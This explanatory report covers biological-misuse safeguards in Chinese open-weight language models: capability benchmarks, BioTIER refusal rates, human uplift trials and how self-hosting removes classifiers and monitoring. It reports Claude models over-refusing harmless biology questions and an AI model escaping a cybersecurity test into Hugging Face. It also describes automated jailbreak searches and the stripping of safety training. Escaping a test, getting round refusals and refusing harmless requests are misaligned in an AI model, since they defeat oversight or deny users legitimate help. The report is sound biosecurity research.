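# Biological Misuse Safeguards in Chinese Frontier and Open-Weight Language Models

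## Biological safeguards, open weights and the Chinese models concerned

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and carry out longer tasks on a computer. The text includes textbooks and journal articles, so a capable model can explain a good deal of biology at whatever level a user needs. Biological safeguards are the measures that developers and hosts take to prevent a model from helping anyone obtain, make or improve a dangerous pathogen (an organism that causes disease) or a toxin. Chinese companies now make most of the heavily used models that anyone can download, and a downloaded model comes without most of these safeguards.

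The danger depends on what researchers call uplift, which is how much better a person can do a task with the model than with books, search engines and colleagues alone. Past cases suggest that a lack of written knowledge was rarely the main obstacle. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and members with scientific degrees, but its attempts at biological weapons failed, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway used a nerve agent. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory who had worked on the bacterium for years. He had the practical skill that the cult lacked. A model therefore adds little to a library by reciting a textbook, but it supplies some of what a novice is missing if it can suggest why an experiment failed.

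Such help is hard to police because most of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A team developing a vaccine has to know how a virus grows in culture, how it enters a cell and which mutations let it escape antibodies. Someone trying to make the virus more dangerous would start from the same facts and might ask for them in the same words. Blocking the whole topic would shut out medical students, hospital laboratories and drug companies, who vastly outnumber any attackers. Developers therefore have to decide which requests within the topic to refuse. Stricter rules stop more dangerous requests but also cause more over-refusal, the field's term for declining harmless ones.

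Over-refusal also sends people to other models. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall describes a case from the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it switched to a downloadable Chinese model. That case involved computer security, but a virologist whose assistant keeps declining ordinary questions can switch models in the same way.

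### One request, on a closed service and on a private machine

A closed model, which users reach only through its developer's service or a licensed host, can have several safeguards against a person seeking step-by-step help in producing a dangerous virus. The person usually needs an account, which gives the developer at least an email address and often a payment card. The developer can also require proof of an employer or institution before allowing work on sensitive biology. An input classifier, a smaller model, scores each request for danger and blocks those that score too high. If a request gets through, the main model may still refuse, because developers reward such refusals late in training. If the model starts to answer, an output classifier checks the text as it appears and can stop it partway. The developer also logs the conversations, so staff or monitoring software may notice a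 pattern over several weeks that no single message reveals, and close the account. Services differ in how many of these checks they run, and how strictly.

Trained refusal is a model-level safeguard, built into the model itself. Account checks, classifiers and monitoring are system-level safeguards, or guardrails, which are separate programs and procedures that the developer runs around the model.

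An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, or parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the necessary hardware can run or alter the model. Many people call such models open source, but as Hall notes, the developers don't usually release the training data or code.

A person who downloads an open-weight model can run it on private or rented machines, which is known as self-hosting. The developer then has no account to check, and the user holds the only log. The input and output classifiers are also missing, because they run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse certain requests, which the user can also alter. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, a blog explainer for people who work in policy,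 lists much the same losses and adds the concern that the owner of a copy can train it on specialist material, making it better at the subject the developer wanted to restrict.

Self-hosting users can install guardrails, and a hospital or bank may well do so, but the person in the example has no reason to. Open-weight models are also harder to fix after release. When a developer finds that its closed model answers something it should not, it can change the model or the classifiers for every user at once, but it cannot change the copies of an open-weight model that thousands of people already have.

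Instead of downloading open-weight models, many users pay a cloud company to run them, often through OpenRouter, a marketplace where one account gives access to models from many developers. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers already offering Kimi K3 there on the day the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the model's weights. Such hosts have user accounts and can keep logs and run classifiers, but each host decides whether to do so, and a user who dislikes one host's rules can switch to another.

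Hardware puts some limit on self-hosting. Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, and Interconnected, a blog that covered the release, described the computing resources needed to run it as considerable. Ordinary home computers fall far short. But Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, estimate that a smaller model from the American chip company Nvidia, with 120 billion parameters, will run on a powerful laptop. The expense of running the largest models probably deters casual users, but it would not deter a group that can pay for rented servers. The price of a given level of ability also keeps falling as developers fit more into smaller models.

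Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, attributes much of the danger to the harness, the software that turns a chatbot into an agent able to open files, run code and act without supervision. Her examples come from computer security. In biology, the equivalent would be a harness that connects the model to literature searches and software for analysing genetic sequences. The developer of a closed service can limit what an agent may access, but users who host a model themselves control those permissions.

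### The Chinese developers and their models

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them. It released a preview of its large model V4 Pro in April 2026 and an update, V4 Pro 0813, in August. NVIDIA (2026), which hosts a copy of the update, gives its Hugging Face release date as 13 August and its licence as MIT. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026) puts the update at 1.7 trillion parameters and 893 gigabytes.

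On 10 September DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash, a 552-billion-parameter model that it rated above V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model page again lists an MIT licence. A further version followed in October. From 14 September DeepSeek's own service sent all V4 Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, and the company planned to do so until a V4.1-Pro was ready. Anyone who downloaded V4 Pro in August can still run that copy, with the safety training it had then.

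Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 through its own platform from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. *China Focus* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described the 2.8-trillion-parameter model as the largest open-weight model to date. It also reported that K3 ranked third on the index of the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's licence is more restrictive than DeepSeek's. According to Willison, a company that sells access to models and whose group revenue exceeds 20 million dollars over any twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. According to Interconnected, the threshold is so low that almost every cloud platform reselling models already meets it. The clause protects Moonshot's income but does not address misuse, and a licence is unlikely to deter someone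 planning an attack.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has since replaced K3 as Moonshot's top model. It launched in October, is the same size as K3 and entered the Artificial Analysis index in fourth place (China Daily, *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model*, 2026). Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from parts of the model's training to limit its skill at cyberattacks. The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

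Z.ai is the international name of Zhipu, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models. *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to reach the top three worldwide on a major benchmark. Z.ai released the next model, GLM-5.3, to users but delayed publishing its weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The delay was short, and noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the weights to 25 August, three days before Z.ai's own deadline. It describes the licence as close to MIT apart from one clause with a threshold of 10 billion dollars. Z.ai also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the plain MIT licence.

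Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, has released many open-weight Qwen models of all sizes, but it has withheld the weights of its best ones since late 2025. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, also from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Qwen3.7-Max was closed. In July Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights. The newest releases from Alibaba and Z.ai, Qwen4-Max and GLM-5.4, date from November. Xinhua's review of that month's AI news, *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), covers both but does not mention published weights for either. Qwen4-Max is more likely closed than open, because Alibaba has tended to withhold the weights of its Max models.

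According to Brand and Lambert, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the highest-ranked open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index in October. Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November. The company said it would soon publish the weights and a system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks), and would pay particular attention to cyber and biological risks, according to *科技要闻｜科技周回顾（11.2～11.6）* (高, 2026) in the business outlet Caijing.

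Companies outside China also publish weights. Meta's Llama was the most downloaded family on Hugging Face until Qwen passed it. OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in August 2025, and the French company Mistral has published weights since 2023. Brand and Lambert call Beam 1.0, a 501-billion-parameter model from the American start-up Reflection, the strongest American model with a permissive licence, though not the most capable open model available. All of these models lose their guardrails in the same way once downloaded. The Chinese models get more attention here because they are the most capable and most used open-weight models.

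### How many people use them

Hall cites a 2026 Mozilla report on open models, which found that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), were Chinese and open-weight. UC Today's *Mozilla Report* puts Chinese open-weight models at more than 60% of the traffic among the top ten. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that by November Chinese models were handling 119.1 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter and had led the platform for 29 weeks running.

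OpenRouter, however, covers only a small part of AI use. Its customers are largely developers who compare models by price, and most ChatGPT and Claude users have no contact with it. The same People's Daily Online article puts token use within China at more than 500 trillion a day, so a record week for Chinese models on OpenRouter equals roughly 3% of a week's use in China. Estimates differ on how much AI use goes to open models from all countries. Mozilla gave a figure of roughly a third of real-world use when it launched its report, while the Open Source Initiative, in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, cited 20% of token volume from the same work. Both put open models' share of revenue at only 4%.

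Downloads come closer to measuring self-hosting, though a download may go unused and an automated system may fetch the same file many times. Xinhua, citing Hugging Face data, reported that Chinese models made up 41% of the platform's downloads in the year to July 2026. UC Today reports 942 million Hugging Face downloads for Qwen and 476 million for Llama. China's industry ministry claims more than 10 billion downloads for all Chinese models, over ten times the Hugging Face figure for Qwen, the largest family. The ministry must be including other platforms or counting differently, so the Hugging Face numbers are safer to rely on.

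Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reported in August that American companies were adopting Chinese models as the gap with closed American ones narrowed. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a model for South-East Asian languages from Alibaba's Qwen, and by March 2026 Alibaba's models had more user-made variants on Hugging Face than Google's and Meta's combined. Whoever makes a variant determines, deliberately or through carelessness, how much of Alibaba's safety training it keeps.

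## What Chinese models can do in biology

A model's failure to refuse matters only if its answer would have helped. Researchers estimate how much a model could help with several kinds of test. Knowledge questions with fixed answers are the easiest to run, but they test recall and reasoning and little of what laboratory work requires. Troubleshooting questions describe a failed experiment and ask the model to find the cause, which is closer to the help a novice would want from an experienced colleague. In agent tasks, the model uses software tools to finish a job, such as writing instructions for a laboratory robot. These tests all examine the model alone. To measure uplift, researchers have to give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare what the two groups accomplish. They have tested Chinese models on many question sets and agent tasks, but have run very few trials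 with people.

### The Virology Capabilities Test and its relatives

SecureBio, an American non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety. The test measures the ability to give practical help with troubleshooting virology experiments, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from Meta. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. This scoring is strict enough that random guessing on a ten-statement question would succeed about once in a thousand tries, and even specialists get low scores. On the original version, virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1% and the best model 43.8%,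 according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field.

The newest scores for Chinese models come from a competitor, Reflection AI. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, an American open-weight model, with 12 others that the company classes as open, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max. Reflection used a revised version of the virology test and only the 107 questions that need no pictures, leaving out 172 that do. Each model had three attempts at every question, without tools. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for human experts on the same questions.

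Reflection also ran three other SecureBio tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory knowledge, and World-Class Biology requires written answers to advanced research problems.

| Test | Questions | Human reference | Chinese models |
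|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 107 | 21.1% | GLM-5.2 56.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 52%, Kimi K3 50.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | GLM-5.2 60.7%, Kimi K3 60%, Qwen3.8-Max 60%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 60% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | Kimi K3 59.3%, Qwen3.8-Max 59%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 47.7% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | Kimi K3 47.9%, Qwen3.8-Max 43.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 38.2%, GLM-5.3 37.5% |

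The Chinese models beat the human reference on all four tests, usually by a wide margin, but they are not unusual among open-weight models. Beam scored 61% on the pathogen test, the highest of the 13 models, and tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro on the virology test.

Reflection had a reason to want rival models to score well, because it justified releasing Beam partly by arguing that comparable models were already available. But SecureBio wrote the questions, and on three of the four tests the marking was mechanical. On the other, World-Class Biology, a jury of three language models marked the written answers. Two of them, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, might favour answers from newer models in their own families. The first three tests in the table also counted refusals as wrong, so a model that refused often would know more than its score suggests.

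Results on agent tasks are similar. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on three tasks: writing code for liquid-handling robots, designing DNA fragments that a laboratory could join together, and getting a DNA order past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. When a robot in a real laboratory ran scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini, it assembled DNA with the expected sequences.

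Reflection gave 13 models the fragment and screening tasks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed every attempt at the fragment task. Kimi K3 had the highest average on the screening task, 46.2%, as graded by the same jury of language models. Each task used only ten DNA sequences, and Reflection did not order or assemble any DNA. A commercial supplier might have caught sequences that the test's screening tools missed.

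### Shanghai AI Lab's early-warning level

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, assessed 18 models, including DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and six from Alibaba. It sorts models into three zones. Models in the green zone need only routine monitoring. Those in the yellow zone have crossed an early-warning threshold and need stronger safeguards and controlled release. Those in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further until the developer has reduced the risk. The lab put no model in the red zone, but it could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

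The lab calculates its yellow lines from test scores, and it set two for biology. The troubleshooting line uses two tests. In BioLP-Bench, each laboratory protocol contains a planted error that would ruin the experiment, and human experts identified 38.4% of these errors. ProtocolQA consists of multiple-choice questions about protocols, and experts score 79% on it. The line is the average of the experts' error rates on the two tests, 61.6% and 21%, which comes to 41.3%. A model crosses the line if its error rate is lower.

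DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9% on ProtocolQA, the best result of any model and only about two points below the experts. On BioLP-Bench, which is not multiple choice, it found only 20.9% of the errors. Its average error rate across the two tests was therefore about 51%, safely above the line. OpenAI's o4-mini came closest to the line, at about 45%. The lab had made little effort to draw out the models' best performance, and it thought more thorough testing might show that some had already crossed the line.

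The line for hazardous knowledge, 55%, works differently because it mixes ability with refusal. The lab averages four figures, and a higher average is safer:

- the error rate on WMDP-Biology, 1,273 multiple-choice questions that stand in for weapons-related knowledge
- the error rate on predicting whether a protein is toxic
- the refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests.

The lab set the line using a human expert score of 60.5% on WMDP-Biology, an assumed expert score of 80% on protein toxicity, and a required refusal rate of 80% on both sets of requests. DeepSeek-R1's figures were 13.7%, 11.6%, 84.5% and 50.4%, which average about 40%. Qwen-3-32B in reasoning mode averages about 21%. On the published scores, every Chinese model falls on the unsafe side of the line, and only Claude 4 Sonnet and the smallest Llama model fall on the safe side.

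The Llama model got its place mainly because it refused most harmful requests. It still outscored the experts on WMDP-Biology, as did every other model, including a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters, so the test no longer helps to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. The finding that most models may be in the yellow zone is therefore due in large part to weak refusals. The lab called its lines preliminary and acknowledged as gaps in its evidence that it had run no trials with people and had no access to the Virology Capabilities Test.

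Version 1.5 of the assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), did not fill those gaps. It tested newer models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7 for five other kinds of risk but did not repeat the biology and chemistry tests, so the lab's biology scores predate DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5. In November Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai published companion guidance for open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, keep the red and yellow lines but argue that open-weight models need more conservative triggers, because their developers can't restrict access or monitor use after release. By that reasoning, a score that is tolerable for a closed model could be a warning sign for DeepSeek or GLM.

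### Trials with people

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest trial so far of whether models help novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. A random half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

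The trial's three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference to the main result. That result is weak evidence because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

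The smaller results suggest a modest benefit. In the model group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Participants with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model raises the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

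Models seem to help more with computer-based biology tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports a 2026 study with eight sets of these tasks, in which novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Writing a whole attack plan is harder, and trials of that task have found less benefit from models. RAND, an American research institute, compared teams with and without models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were.

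Amazon has since run a larger planning trial with stricter rules, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers defined non-experts in advance. For biology, these were people who had passed at least one relevant university-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. One group planned with a model from the start, another never had one, and a third wrote a plan without a model and then revised it with one. Experts who did not know which group had written a plan judged its accuracy, completeness and chance of success. Some plans written with a model earned ratings for instruction as high as an expert teacher's, but the researchers confirmed a material benefit only for radiological weapons and found none for biological ones.

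Reflection's trial is the only one of these to use a Chinese model. The company recruited 20 people with no scientific education and gave ten Kimi K3 and the other ten an early version of Beam. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, and an expert marked the plans against 14 criteria. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one person scored 56 points, about 85% of the group's total.

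Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support so firm a conclusion, because it had no group working without a model to measure uplift against. The zeros do suggest that most people with no background make no real progress in five hours with either model. The 56 is harder to dismiss, since biosecurity planners worry much more about the rare person who succeeds than about the average. With ten people in the group, no one can tell whether the model, the person or luck produced it.

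### How much does hands-on skill matter?

Many experts think models will struggle to help novices make weapons because much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and doing and find hard to put into words. Examples include keeping a culture free of contamination and recognizing unhealthy cells at a glance. If these experts are right, a novice could get perfect instructions from a model and still fail.

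In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They conclude that language models can describe in words much of what makes such a project succeed, based on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb and on past efforts to write down the steps of producing contagious viruses. They also report that three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave them accurate guidance in conversation on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

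Those conversations establish that the text was accurate, but no novice tried to follow it. Scientists also know which questions to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can do neither, which may explain why high benchmark scores did not lead to success in the lab. The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can succeed at chemistry, but it doesn't show how many others failed, and growing a virus takes different skills from making explosives.

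The wet-laboratory trial has evidence for both sides. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that people learn bench skills by watching. But more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit skill. Participants also often failed to assemble DNA because the models gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, problems that better information could fix. The DNA-design task that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed without a failure tests a closely related skill, so the trial may understate what novices could do with current models. Producing the virus remained difficult for nearly everyone, and no trial has yet shown how much a better model would help.

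### What this implies for Chinese models

The bench trial used American models from mid-2025, and current Chinese models are more than a year newer. The best score on the original virology test was 43.8%, and several Chinese models now exceed 50% on the revised text-only version. The two versions differ too much for an exact comparison, but it is reasonable to assume that Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 would help a novice at least as much as the models in the trial did. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers in the trial, and a downloaded copy of an open-weight model normally runs without them too.

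One reason for doubt is that laboratory problems are often visual. Six in ten participants with access to models uploaded images for analysis, but Reflection's virology scores for Chinese models exclude every question with a picture. It is therefore unclear how well those models can judge a photograph of a failing experiment, which directly affects how useful they are in the lab.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and Reflection chose people with no scientific education. Someone with a biology degree and a self-hosted Chinese model would probably gain more than the participants in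 either trial, but neither trial measured how much.

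## How often Chinese models refuse dangerous biology questions

The first widely repeated claims that Chinese models answer almost anything date from early 2025, just after DeepSeek-R1 drew worldwide attention. They came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the network equipment company Cisco, and Enkrypt AI, a Boston firm that sells AI security tools. Later accounts often merge the three, usually by attaching Cisco's percentage to Amodei's statement, and so report a bioweapons score that nobody measured.

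### Three early claims about DeepSeek

In February 2025, Amodei said on the ChinaTalk podcast that a DeepSeek model had done worst in Anthropic's test of whether models produce information about biological weapons. He did not specify which DeepSeek model or give any scores. He had reasons to stress the danger, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and the same interview covered how Washington should update its export controls after R1. Later tests with published methods also put DeepSeek models at or near the bottom, which makes his claim plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it.

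Cisco researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, tested models on 50 prompts chosen at random from HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful requests in seven categories such as cybercrime and misinformation. For each request, a program searched for a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's R1 failed to block a jailbreak for any of the 50 prompts. OpenAI's o1-preview failed on 26%, and SecurityWeek reported failure rates between 36% and 96% for the other models.

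Cisco's percentages measure how well a model resists deliberate attack, and a model that does badly may still refuse the same request when it is asked plainly. Few of the 50 prompts can have been about biology. In the category for chemical and biological harm, R1, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o reportedly did equally badly. Cisco's test is therefore good evidence that R1 was easy to jailbreak, but not that it was worse on biology than the two American models.

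Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* reported Enkrypt's claim that R1 was three and a half times as likely as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear content. The article gave the ratio without the underlying rates, so R1's rate could still be low. The ratio also combines all four kinds of weapon, so it doesn't isolate biological content. The example in the article was mustard gas, a chemical agent, and scientists have known about its effects on DNA for years.

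### How BioTIER measures refusal

Much better evidence arrived in 2026 from SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe a benchmark of 542 prompts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote them by hand, and a prompt went in only if reviewers agreed on it after three rounds. The prompts fall into three sets:

- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts on the narrowest and most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain a live high-risk pathogen. A model should refuse these for everyone.
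- Biomedical Dual-Use has 149 prompts on research that someone could misuse but that scientists have good reason to ask about, such as why a virus-growing experiment is failing. A model should refuse these for the general public and could answer them for verified researchers.
- Related Biology has 144 harmless prompts that a model should always answer. One asks how to tell the antibodies left by a vaccine from those left by an infection.

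The first two sets make up the 398 prompts that models should refuse. Sixty of the 144 harmless prompts are deliberately close to the boundary, on subjects such as biosafety rules and the diplomatic history of biological weapons. The specialists also varied the tone, length and directness of the prompts, so that a model can't score well just by reacting to alarming words.

Marshall and colleagues gave every prompt to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each, which produced 3,980 responses per model to the dangerous prompts. They sent each prompt as a single message with no tools or earlier conversation, and used the model's highest reasoning setting where available. They counted requests blocked by the developer's service as refusals. For the remaining responses, three smaller models (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) voted on whether the response contained the specific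 details the prompt asked for. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, and general background without the requested details counted as a refusal. All three models agreed about 96% of the time.

### Scores from spring and summer 2026

| Model | Developer | Weights | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 96.4% | 76.3% |
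| Grok 4.20 | xAI (US) | Closed | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | Closed | 73.4% | 98–100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI (US) | Open | 47.1% | 98–100% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | Open | 33.4% | 98–100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI (China) | Open | Below 30% | 95–98% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI (China) | Open | Below 30% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | Open | Below 30% | 98–100% |
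| Three Mistral models | Mistral (France) | Some open | 9.1–10.2% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | Open | 5.6% | 98–100% |

GLM-5.2 refused dangerous prompts more often than any other Chinese model, but it still answered two in three. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B and Qwen3.7-Max refused slightly fewer, between 30% and 33%. Marshall and colleagues class Qwen3.7-Max as open-weight, although Alibaba kept its weights closed. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary for general readers, notes that no open-weight model refused half of the dangerous prompts.

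BioTIER's 149 dual-use prompts, which concern research that verified users ought to be able to discuss, explain only part of these models' low refusal rates. A model that answered all of them and refused all 249 catastrophic prompts would refuse about 63% of the full set. A model that refuses 30% of the 398 prompts refuses about 119, so even if all of those were catastrophic, it would still answer 130 catastrophic prompts. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered at least nine in ten of the catastrophic prompts.

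Some American models also refused few of the questions. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B refused fewer than 30%, Google's Gemini 2.5 models between 9% and 12%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 series between 11% and 26%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused only 28.1%, although Anthropic made the strictest models in the test. Refusal rates rose sharply in the next generation of American models, to between 45% and 54% for Gemini 3 and between 47% and 73% for GPT-5. The Chinese models' rates look much like those of American models a generation earlier, but Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were their makers' leading models at the time of the test, whereas most of the American models with low rates were old or small.

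OpenAI's two open-weight models had refusal rates of 47.1% and 37.1%, higher than any Chinese model's and several times the Mistral family's, so publishing weights does not by itself cause a low refusal rate.

The four strictest models, all versions of Claude, also had a gap, with a single topic accounting for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts they answered. Marshall and colleagues withhold the topic for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it, so someone who tries several models will get an answer to nearly all of the dangerous prompts.

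### Beam and the newer Chinese models

Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came out too late for SecureBio's paper, but Reflection AI included all four when it ran BioTIER on the same 13 models as its skill tests. Reflection's own open-weight model, Beam, refused 64.6% of the dangerous prompts and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. Two other open-weight models, Muse Glimmer and gpt-oss-120B, refused 77.1% and 61.3% of the dangerous prompts. The other ten models, including all the Chinese ones, refused 35.9% or less.

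These figures are not directly comparable with SecureBio's. Reflection ran each prompt three times instead of ten and used a different jury, which included gpt-oss-120B itself. That model scored 14 points higher with Reflection than with SecureBio, while GLM-5.2 scored 33.4% with SecureBio and at most 35.9% with Reflection. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, and it clearly shows that the summer's Chinese releases refused far less than the best American open-weight models.

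Beam shows what a developer of open-weight models can do. Reflection trained a separate copy of the model for safety and then merged its behaviour into the final one. Safety examples made up 1.6% of that copy's fine-tuning data, and safety exercises had a 5% weight in its reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. If such small shares are enough to give Beam twice the refusal rate of the best Chinese models, the low Chinese rates probably reflect developers' priorities more than any technical limit.

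Reflection has a commercial interest in showing that Beam is safer than its rivals. Beam was trained to prioritize refusing catastrophic prompts, but it refused slightly fewer of them (62.9%) than of the dual-use prompts (67.3%).

### Over-refusal

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly every dangerous prompt, but it also refused almost a quarter of the harmless ones, about 34 of 144 in a typical run. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7% of the harmless prompts, and most other Claude models in the strict group answered between 86% and 89%. Most of the other 40-odd models answered more than 98%. Claude models' wrong refusals were mostly of prompts near the boundary between harmless and dangerous, so a student asking about cell biology would rarely notice them, but a public health researcher or a historian of biological weapons might. Marshall and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models refuse conceptual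 questions more often than other developers' models do, while practical questions account for a larger share of refusals by recent OpenAI and Google models.

The newest Claude models have gone further. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic said in November that it had been reducing false alarms from its safety classifiers. A working biologist comparing models that autumn would have found that the American model declined roughly half of the harmless questions, while Chinese models answered nearly all of them.

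Raising the refusal rate does not always cause this problem. Between May and July, Google raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate from 45.5% to 73.5%, and the model's score on harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points. The problem appears mostly above 90%, where the remaining dangerous requests are hardest to tell apart from harmless ones. A Chinese developer starting from 30% could raise its refusal rate substantially before reaching that range.

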